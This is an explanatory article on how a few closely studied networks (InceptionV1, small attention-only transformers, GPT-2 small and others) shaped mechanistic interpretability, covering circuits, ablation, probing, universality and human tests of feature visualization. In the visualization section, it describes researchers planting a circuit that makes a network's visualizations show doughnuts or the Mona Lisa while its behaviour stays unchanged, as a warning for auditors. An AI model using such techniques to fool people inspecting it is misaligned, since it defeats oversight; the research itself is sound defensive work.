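# How a Few Closely Studied Neural Networks Shaped Interpretability Research

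## Features, circuits and the reasons for studying one network closely

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Developers don't choose the weights themselves but design a training process that adjusts them step by step until the network does well on some task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers don't need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and almost never do. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those mechanisms from the network's internals. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning compiled software back into readable source code. *Mechanistic?*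 (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name to Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, who wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision.

Researchers want to explain networks in general, but they can study only a few in detail. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, yet say they have only begun to understand one vision model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, a 2025 paper on how circuits vary across inputs, describes most current work as ad hoc interpretation of a fixed task in a fixed model.

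Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. Each network studied is a single instance, with its own architecture, starting weights and training data, but researchers want to make claims about a whole population of networks, most of which nobody has examined. A psychologist in that position would try to draw a representative sample of people. Nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like, and most available models exist because a company or laboratory had its own reasons to train them.

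A handful of networks have become reference models. Researchers have studied them so closely and so often that they now judge other claims and methods against findings about these networks.

### Neurons, layers and transformers

An artificial neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. The neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. A layer is a set of neurons that operate at the same stage. Their activations form a list of numbers, called a vector, which the next layer takes as its input. In a vision network, the first layer receives pixels and the last gives a score for each possible label.

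Most language models use a different design, the transformer. The model first converts each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector. A series of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block contains an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which is made of ordinary neurons that process each token position separately. A final step converts the vector at each position into scores, called logits, one for every token that might come next.

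Each layer of a transformer reads from the vector at a token position and adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and every layer exchanges information through it.

Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier token positions to later ones. An attention layer contains several, which run in parallel and add their results to the residual stream independently. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head works in three steps:

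1. It computes a value vector for every position, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. For each position $i$ it forms a weighted mixture of those vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The number $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$.
3. It adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

The attention pattern $A$ determines where a head copies information from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it copies and in what form that information arrives. Researchers can therefore study the pattern separately from the matrices. Some heads have very simple patterns. For example, a previous-token head attends mostly to the token just before the current one.

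### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and the simplest case is a single neuron. For example, InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah's group studied, has neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, and the feature they represent is a curve at that angle.

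A circuit is a set of network components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. One circuit in InceptionV1 produces a car detector, whose input weights make it respond when an image patch has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked that it was not responding to some subtle quality shared by cats and cars. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons that each respond to five things involves 25 possible relationships. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions for them.

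The word "circuit" has also shifted in meaning. In *Zoom In*, the parts of a circuit are features. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies the language model GPT-2 small, uses a coarser definition in which the parts are whole components such as attention heads. Two papers that both report a circuit can therefore have found different kinds of object.

### How researchers test an explanation

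It is easy to invent a plausible explanation of what a component does, so researchers test explanations by intervening on the network and observing what changes. One behavior they have studied this way is GPT-2 small's tendency to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component. A researcher might replace one attention head's output with its average over many similar sentences about other people, then check whether the model still prefers "Mary". The average is usually a better replacement than zero, because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on the component's typical output. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results.

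Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. Here the researcher runs the model on the Mary sentence but inserts one head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops, that head was carrying information about the names.

Faithfulness is how well a proposed circuit, run alone, reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. For GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured how much higher the right name scored than the wrong one. The gap averaged 3.56 for the full model, and their circuit came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the full model's performance. A high figure does not prove that the explanation is complete. If a model contains two duplicate mechanisms, either of which is enough to give the right answer, a circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful but would leave out the other. The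 score also depends on the ablation method. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match the model well on average while matching it poorly on individual inputs.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Probing involves no intervention, so a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that in early studies without proper controls, some probes seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then confirm with interventions.

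None of these tests compares an explanation with ground truth, the known correct answer. A network that learned its own weights usually has no such answer. Networks that many people have already examined are appealing largely because the accumulated findings are the closest available substitute.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

*Zoom In* opened a series of articles on InceptionV1 and gave the field much of its vocabulary. It rests on three claims, which its authors called speculative:

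1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

The third claim is universality. Later researchers split it into a strong form, that different networks learn the same features and circuits, and a weak form, that they follow the same underlying principles. Olah and colleagues modelled their three claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third turned out to be badly wrong, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that one of theirs might be wrong too.

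Universality is the most important of the three claims for justifying close study of one network. If the first two were true only of InceptionV1, an accurate description of its curve detectors would apply to just one image classifier from 2014. Olah and colleagues wrote that a failure of universality "wouldn't be completely fatal" to circuits research, and they were right about the method. Researchers could still study the networks that mattered most to society and hope, as the essay puts it, that those networks stop changing every year. But the reference models, such as InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, are not among those networks, and hardly anyone needs assurance about them for their own sake. If universality holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look up each new network's parts in it. The essay also allows for intermediate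 cases, where some lessons carry over and others have to be learned again.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) described its evidence for universality as anecdotal, since it consisted of a couple of low-level features found in several vision networks. The paper proposed that researchers gather stronger evidence by characterising a feature in one network, showing that the same feature forms in others, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours. Finding neurons with correlated activations in two networks is not enough, because a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector would correlate strongly and still be different features.

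Deciding whether two models contain the same circuit requires defining "same." Heads within a transformer layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason for the third head in one model to match the third head in another. Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond: they do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. Only the first is strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same, but agreement on the others makes the identification more convincing.

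Trott argues that this work would still be needed even if automated tools let researchers analyse each new model from scratch, because someone would have to make sense of the separate analyses, and that takes an account of how models resemble each other. In practice, the automated methods that Sharkey and colleagues reviewed in 2025 could find which parts of a network matter for a task that a person had already defined, but did not explain what those parts do.

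### The case for depth

Olah and colleagues favor studying one network closely over studying many lightly because small claims can be tested. It is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, but someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights, and can be shown wrong. Elhage and colleagues chose to begin with very simple networks. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers and alternated attention layers with MLP layers, which the group had made little progress in understanding. They therefore studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, looking for patterns that they could then search for in larger models.

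Wang and colleagues defend closely studying one task in one model because it can reveal phenomena likely to exist elsewhere, as work on laboratory organisms does in biology. This is reasonable, but it relies on universality, the assumption that different networks learn similar features and circuits, which may not hold.

The choice of what to study also introduces a bias, which Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability". Researchers have picked tasks because they are simple to define and analyse, and the successes make an arbitrary task seem easier than it would be. Attempts on less convenient tasks have been less successful.

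### Replication, recurrence and transfer

A finding about a reference model can fail in several ways, which people often confuse. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data and code, replicability as consistent results from new data on the same question, and generalizability as the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations. For neural networks, it helps to define these terms slightly differently, according to which network the second study examines.

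**Replication** means analysing the same network again, with the original materials or new inputs. If this fails, the original finding is in doubt, though the failure can be modest. *The Story is Not the Science*, a 2026 paper on checking interpretability research done by AI agents, describes an agent's analysis of how a model predicts acronyms. A second analysis found an overlapping circuit, but its score for matching the model was 0.72 instead of 0.66, and the discrepancy appeared in all three checks. That casts doubt on the scoring procedure more than on the circuit.

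A more serious problem is that a circuit found on one variant of a task can fail on another variant in the same model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit stayed faithful on the other's variant; in 86, only one did; and in seven, neither did. A circuit that researchers present as the mechanism for a task may therefore explain only how the model handles one particular set of sentences.

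**Recurrence** means that the same finding appears in another network with a different random seed (the starting point for the random choices in training) or a different architecture. A finding that replicates but does not recur is true only of the network studied. Trott tested the easiest case with Pythia, a family of open language models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all with the same training data. The timing of previous-token heads recurred. They emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, in model after model, and a single curve fitted to every run accounted for 95% of the variation. Their location was much less regular. In the smallest models, for instance, they tended to form in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others, so a claim about their exact location would not have recurred. Trott measured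 only the heads' attention patterns, so it remains open whether the heads affect the models' predictions in the same way.

**Transfer** means that a finding from one network holds in a different one. Transfer to production systems, the large models that companies deploy to users, matters most for safety. A finding might recur under every seed of a small network and still not hold in a production system, because production systems differ from the reference models in size, data and training. These differences occur together, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible for a failure. Developers rarely release several seeds of a model or copies from different stages of its training, so outside researchers usually cannot run Trott's kind of test on production systems. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a field that concentrates on toy models may reward methods that do not generalise to the settings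 where safety is at stake.

### The reference models

Two of the six networks, InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, were not built with interpretability in mind. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) designed InceptionV1, under the name GoogLeNet, for an image-recognition contest, and wanted it to run on modest hardware. The parameter counts they list for its layers add up to about 6.8 million, which *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) rounds to 7 million. AlexNet, a well-known predecessor, had 60 million. GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a general language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers trained the other four networks to study them, which made them easier to analyse but less like the networks people use.

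| Reference model | Year | Size | Training task | Belief it supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 2014 (circuits work from 2020) | 22 layers, about 7 million parameters | Sort photographs into 1,000 categories | Many neurons have readable meanings, and the weights between them form readable algorithms |
| Attention-only transformers | 2021 | Two layers or fewer, no MLP layers | Predict the next token | Attention heads combine into simple algorithms, such as continuing a repeated sequence |
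| Toy models of superposition | 2022 | One small hidden layer, with fewer dimensions than features | Reconstruct artificial inputs in which most features are absent | Networks can pack in more features than they have dimensions, which would explain polysemantic neurons |
| GPT-2 small | 2019 (circuit published 2022) | 12 layers with 12 attention heads each | Predict the next token | Researchers can trace a natural language behaviour to a specific circuit |
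| Othello-GPT | 2022 | 8 layers | Predict the next move in the board game Othello | A network that only predicts sequences can form an internal model of the process behind them |
| Modular-addition networks | 2023 | One-layer transformer in the best-known study | Add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number | Researchers can recover the whole algorithm that a network has learned |

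## InceptionV1: readable neurons, and what other vision networks showed

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron takes input from a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights at every position. A neuron that detects vertical edges in one corner of a photograph therefore has identical copies covering the rest of the photograph, and together they form a channel. Interpretability researchers usually treat a whole channel as one neuron, or unit, and average its activation over all positions when they need a single number for an image.

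InceptionV1 has a few ordinary layers followed by nine Inception modules, labelled mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs several branches in parallel on patches of different sizes and passes all their outputs on. The network learned from about a million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a collection in which about a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog. Training rewarded the network only for correct labels, yet Olah's group found neurons that seem to detect curves or fur.

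### Feature visualization

One way to learn what a unit responds to is to collect the photographs that activate it most. But things in photographs often occur together. The top photographs for a feather detector would mostly show birds, so they can't show whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky.

Feature visualization builds an image from scratch instead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out the method on InceptionV1:

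1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the unit's activation.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat.

This is gradient ascent on the input. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$, each step replaces $x$ with $x + \eta \nabla_x a(x)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. The network's weights stay fixed. In principle, the finished image contains only things that raise the activation, so it separates what causes the unit to activate from what merely tends to appear alongside those causes.

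Without further constraints, the method produces fine, noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a classifier go wrong. Researchers therefore add regularisation, which pushes the image towards looking natural. One kind penalises fine detail, for instance by blurring the image a little at every step, though this also suppresses real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes keep growing. The strongest kind uses a second model, trained on real photographs, to keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but it can be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the second model.

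A single optimised image can also show too little of what a neuron responds to. For one unit in mixed4a, the image had two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* then optimised several images together and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog. The same technique revealed the mixture in the cat-and-car neuron. The paper warned in 2017 that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network. Images optimised for random combinations of neurons often looked meaningful too, though less often than those for single neurons.

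### Ten neurons that detect curves

The group's most thorough work concerns ten neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. The group chose curves as an intermediate case. Nearly everyone accepts that vision networks detect edges, but many researchers doubted that they have neurons for ears or heads.

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four of them concern the images that activate the neurons:

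- **Visualization.** Optimising an image for any of the neurons reliably produces a curve.
- **Photographs.** The ImageNet pictures that activate a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Moderate activations come from flatter or misaligned ones.
- **Drawn curves.** The neurons respond to artificial curves near their preferred angle and do not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
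- **Rotation.** When the researchers rotate a photograph, one neuron gradually stops responding as the neuron for the next angle starts.

The other three come from the weights. A method for detecting curves can be read from the connections into the neurons, later neurons use the curve detectors to detect shapes like circles and spirals, and weights set by hand can do a similar job.

The photographs needed the most interpretation. For one neuron, the group labelled more than 800 images by hand without looking at its activations. Strong activations almost always went with curves. But the neuron was active in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and the labeller had noticed no curve in many of the weak cases. When the group weighted each case by its contribution to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves together made up 55%. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors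 and noise, and when they traced what had activated the neuron in some of these images, they found faint curves that the labeller had missed. Their explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

Drawn curves gave a cleaner test because the group could vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, but barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The neurons are therefore more fragile than one would expect of a detector. The ten neurons also left gaps in coverage near the top of the circle. The group partly explained these gaps by pointing to other neurons that respond to curves at two angles.

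Olah and colleagues concede that this evidence doesn't rule out a second trigger. They argue that any such trigger must be rare or weak, and that the evidence meets the standard neuroscientists would apply to a cell in the brain.

### From edges to curves

The weights show how the network builds the curve detectors. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. Later layers combine these into line detectors and small curve detectors, and mixed3b combines those into the full curve detectors.

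In the last step, a 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a full one. When the two prefer the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The full detector is in effect activated by smaller curves that run in the same direction as its own curve at each point. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along the same path, so they suppress the full detector. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the full detector's preferred angle. Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit, and it means that anyone who understands one detector largely understands all ten.

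The picture is simplified in two ways. Many of these connections pass through an intermediate step that compresses the channels, and the published grids multiply the two steps together, ignoring a point where the network sets negative values to zero. The group also did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the account more rigorously by building a replacement for the learned circuit, which has around 50,000 parameters. They set the weights of an artificial curve-detecting network by hand, using the ideas they had read from InceptionV1 rather than copying its weights. On drawn curves with a range of radii and angles, the handmade neurons responded much as the learned ones do, although they coped less well with colours and textures. This is better evidence than a persuasive description of the weights, because neurons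 built from a description that left out something essential would not have worked. However, the evidence is limited to drawn curves, and the small weights that nobody explained may help the learned neurons work on real photographs.

Olah and colleagues described larger circuits in less detail. One spans four layers and recognises dog heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other and then merge into neurons that respond to both. Another involves the car detector in mixed4c. The next layer has no equally clean car detector, and the car feature is instead spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This suggested to the group that the mixing was in some sense deliberate, since the network already had a clean car neuron before the feature was spread out. They introduced the term superposition to describe this case.

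A vision science conference abstract, *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, challenges the view that InceptionV1-style networks build complex features out of simpler parts. In this account, which it calls "composition-by-parts", line segments make a curve, curves make an eye, and eyes and ears make a rabbit. The abstract's alternative gives a larger role to inhibition, which stops a unit from responding. The curve circuit has plenty of inhibition, so the disagreement may be partly about emphasis, but short descriptions of these circuits do tend to list only the parts that excite a neuron.

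### Which other networks had the same features

Olah and colleagues based their case for universality in vision on two families of neurons, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. High-low frequency detectors respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, and they seem to help the network find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. Nobody had predicted them, so they are a better test of whether researchers can discover features rather than confirm the ones they expect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the group's series, shows that they come in rotated copies, as curve detectors do. In the detector the article examines most closely, most of the incoming weights are excitatory on one side and inhibitory on the other.

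For each family, Olah and colleagues show examples from four networks:

| Feature | Networks shown |
|---|---|
| Curve detectors | AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 |
| High-low frequency detectors | AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 |

They also report seeing a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in models trained on Places365 (a collection of scene photographs) instead of ImageNet, and in plain convolutional networks they trained themselves.

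Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks, and they left open whether these features were "the exception or the rule." All of the networks were convolutional. The features come from early layers, where one would most expect agreement, since researchers already accepted that first layers learn Gabor filters. Olah and colleagues also did not show that the same weights build the features in each network. The 2020 evidence therefore supports only the claim that convolutional networks trained on photographs often develop curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. It provides little evidence about dog-head detectors and none about transformers.

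The essay proposed one way to get much stronger evidence. If a feature first found in an artificial network later turned up in animal brains, where nobody had known to look for it, the match would be hard to explain as coincidence. Some neuroscientists told the group that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

### Do the pictures help people predict a neuron?

The curve study took months, although the group had expected it to take a week. Few neurons will ever get that much attention. The group argued that a visualization and the photographs that activate a neuron most usually show its main function at a glance, and a website, OpenAI Microscope, let people browse both. For most of InceptionV1, the claim that neurons are readable depends on whether people can learn what a neuron does from those pictures.

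Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues in Tübingen tested this with volunteers in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed participants reference images for a unit in InceptionV1, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it very weakly. Participants then chose which of two new photographs also activated the unit strongly. Guessing would give 50%. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic visualizations as references, and 92% of the time with real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs.

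The visualizations carry information, but less than the simpler method they were meant to improve on. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 gave the same ordering. People familiar with these networks did no better than newcomers, and units that *Feature Visualization* had singled out as especially interpretable scored only slightly higher than random ones. That small difference supports the group's account of InceptionV1, since it suggests that the published examples were not wildly unrepresentative. However, the task was easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, and participants could tell them apart without knowing exactly what the unit detects.

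Supporters of visualization could reply that it was meant to show what causes a unit to activate, not to compete on this task. An optimised image might separate a dog's eye from the rest of its face, which photographs can't do. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

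| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic visualizations | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and visualizations | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

More than 300 people took part online. The visualizations helped a little, but people with no reference images scored only eight points lower. The two lead researchers, who took the test as experts, scored between 68% and 73%, depending on the kind of reference image. The visualizations' supposed advantage over other reference images in showing which part of a picture causes a unit to respond was too small to detect.

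### Nine networks compared

Both of those studies used InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave people the first kind of task for nine networks, including InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They had some reason to expect newer networks to do better. Larger networks have more units and so might not need to pack several features into each one, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like a person's.

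| What the comparison varied | Networks |
|---|---|
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of building block | ConvNeXt-B (convolutional), ViT-B (a vision transformer) |
| Training data: 1 million ImageNet photographs, or 400 million images first | ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50; ViT-B and Clip ViT-B |
| Resistance to adversarial examples | ResNet-50 and Robust ResNet-50 |

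In each trial, an online worker saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, either all photographs or all visualizations. Two more photographs appeared in the middle, and the worker chose which one matched the strongly activating set. A unit's score was the share of correct answers. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses across 767 units from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed checks for attention and honest effort.

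With photographs as references, all nine networks scored around 80%. None did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest, while ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did worse. Networks that classified images more accurately were no more readable with photographs, and appeared less readable with visualizations. Visualizations were less helpful than photographs in every network tested with both.

The paper is not entirely consistent about how much worse the newer networks were. Its summary suggests that interpretability has been sacrificed for accuracy in modern networks, but most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. The researchers had set ten percentage points as the smallest gap that would matter in practice, and they concluded that there were no practically relevant differences. They also sampled the networks differently, taking GoogLeNet's units only from the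 final layer of each Inception module, to match earlier studies, but including layers inside the blocks of the other convolutional networks. The safest reading is that a decade of progress did not make units easier to interpret and may have made them slightly harder.

The results were more troubling when the researchers made the task harder by replacing the photographs with the most extreme activations with ones from the 99th percentile, which still means strong activation. For ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50, the only networks they tested this way, scores with photographs fell sharply and scores with visualizations fell almost to chance. The units that people had read best in the easier version did not reliably stay readable. A person can therefore recognise what activates a unit most and still have a poor idea of what it does the rest of the time. Olah's group had also looked at weak activations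 for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but hardly any other units have been studied this way.

InceptionV1 also influenced the field through the settings for feature visualization, which researchers had tuned mainly on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues found that these settings did not work well on other networks, and that in extreme cases the best values differed between two units in the same layer. They had to write a procedure that chose the settings separately for each unit. It ran the optimisation until progress slowed, then looked for the most varied set of images that still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. Other networks may therefore have seemed to have messier features partly because researchers had used InceptionV1's settings on them. This can't explain the weaker scores for ConvNeXt and the vision transformers with photographs, because photographs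 need no tuning.

Human testing is too expensive to extend much further. Covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would have cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore replaced the participants with a model that estimates how similar two images look. It compares each of the two middle photographs with both sets of references and estimates the probability of matching them correctly. Its average scores for different networks correlated with the human averages at 0.98. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80, close to the highest figure that the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the model to select units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that it predicted people would find very easy or very hard, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

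They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less readable units, and the same trade-off appeared within single networks as training went on. This strengthens the suspicion that the 2023 study raised with only nine networks. InceptionV1 is not especially accurate by later standards, so the networks that replaced it probably have somewhat less readable neurons.

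### How a visualization can mislead

The tests with volunteers measured how much people learn from visualizations. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether the visualizations themselves are accurate.

They began by showing that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. In InceptionV1, they added a small circuit around a unit that responds to feathers. Part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from the artificial images generated during visualization, with over 99% accuracy. The altered unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but when the input is artificial, the circuit passes on the activation of a doughnut unit instead, so anyone who visualizes the feather unit sees a doughnut. Altering the whole last layer this way lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a variation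 on the circuit, they could make the units show the Mona Lisa. In another network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 units in a layer produce nearly identical visualizations with no loss of accuracy.

The demonstration matters for auditors, who may one day examine networks whose developers have something to hide. Nobody suspects InceptionV1's makers of having done this, but the demonstration raised the question of whether something similar happens by accident. To find out, the researchers tested the unaltered InceptionV1, using its last layer, where each unit stands for a known category. They made a visualization for each category and compared the activations it caused, layer by layer, with those caused by real photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category and 0 means as similar as photographs of different categories. Through the first two thirds of the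 network, the visualizations scored around 0, so the activations from a "cat" visualization resembled those from a cat photograph about as little as the activations from a pizza photograph did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This is a serious objection for units near the output, because the synthesized image evidently activates them through a different path in the network than a photograph does. The objection is weaker for the curve detectors, which are only a few layers from the pixels. That leaves much less room for a second path, and visualization was only one of seven arguments for the detectors.

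The paper also contains a mathematical argument about what a visualization could ever guarantee. Suppose that visualization works perfectly and finds the inputs where a unit's activation $f$ is highest and lowest, along with the values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. How well can someone then predict $f(x)$ for a new image? They could always guess the midpoint, and would never be wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

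The researchers prove that no method can guarantee a more accurate prediction. For any unit, another possible unit has exactly the same visualization, and the prediction for it is at least that far off. This holds even if one knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. Among the kinds of function they considered, exact prediction was possible only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input.

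This result means that a visualization can't be treated as proof of what a unit does. It doesn't show that visualizations are useless, since the volunteers who scored 82% were plainly learning something from them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form ideas rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence, which is close to how Olah's group had handled the curve detectors.

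### Better pictures, or better units

Researchers have responded to these problems in two ways. Some have tried to improve the pictures. Ghiasi and colleagues adapted feature visualization to vision transformers, where the standard method gives incoherent images. Zimmermann and colleagues left this adapted method out of the nine-network study because one step adds so much noise that it amounts to a random search for images that activate the unit, and without that step the images became unintelligible again. The study therefore scored the vision transformers using only photographs. Fel and colleagues' MACO, from 2023, constrains the frequencies in the image in an attempt to make visualization work on newer and deeper networks. More natural pictures may well help people, but the mathematical limit still applies to any method that describes a unit by the images that activate it most.

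Another way to improve visualizations is to change the network instead of the visualization method. Robust ResNet-50 was trained to resist adversarial examples, which should leave fewer of the meaningless patterns that spoil visualizations. The training did help. With visualizations as references, people interpreted this network's units significantly better than those of every other network tested except GoogLeNet, though they still did much better with photographs as references.

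The other response is to stop treating single neurons as the things to explain. Olah's group had always defined features as directions, and used neurons because they were convenient and often worked. Later researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. These rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The researchers found curve detectors that no single neuron had revealed, at some of the angles missing from the original family. They also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. The original account of the ten neurons still holds, but it only partly explained how the network represents curves, even though this was the best-studied part of the best-studied vision network.

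It also changes what the scores for newer networks might mean. All the tests with volunteers measured individual units, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes each feature has its own unit. If a vision transformer spreads its features across many units, people will find those units hard to read even if the features themselves are simple.

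## Two-layer attention-only transformers and induction heads

Chris Olah and several colleagues later turned from image classifiers to language models at Anthropic, an AI company. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their small transformers because they found it hard to form hypotheses about the neurons in those layers. The exceptions were some neurons near the start of the network that often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The researchers called this omission a major weakness of their work, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

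Leaving out the MLP layers also simplifies the mathematics. For a fixed set of attention patterns, an attention-only transformer is linear, apart from a rescaling step that the researchers set aside. They could therefore multiply the matrices along any path from an input token to the logits to calculate that path's effect on every possible next token. The nonlinear function inside each MLP neuron would prevent this.

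### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head computes its pattern by comparing positions. It multiplies the residual stream at the current position $i$ by one matrix to get a query, and the residual stream at each position $j$ by another to get a key. The score for each pair is

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j).$$

The softmax function then converts the scores for position $i$ into shares of attention that add up to 1. Elhage and colleagues call this part of the head the query-key (QK) circuit, and it determines where the head attends. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ make up the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines how attending to a token changes the logits.

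In a one-layer model, the two circuits together produce three-token patterns such as "keep … in mind". When the current token is "in", the QK circuit directs attention to an earlier "keep", and the OV circuit raises the logit for "mind". The separation between the circuits also causes mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay", because the OV circuit has the same effect whichever token is attending.

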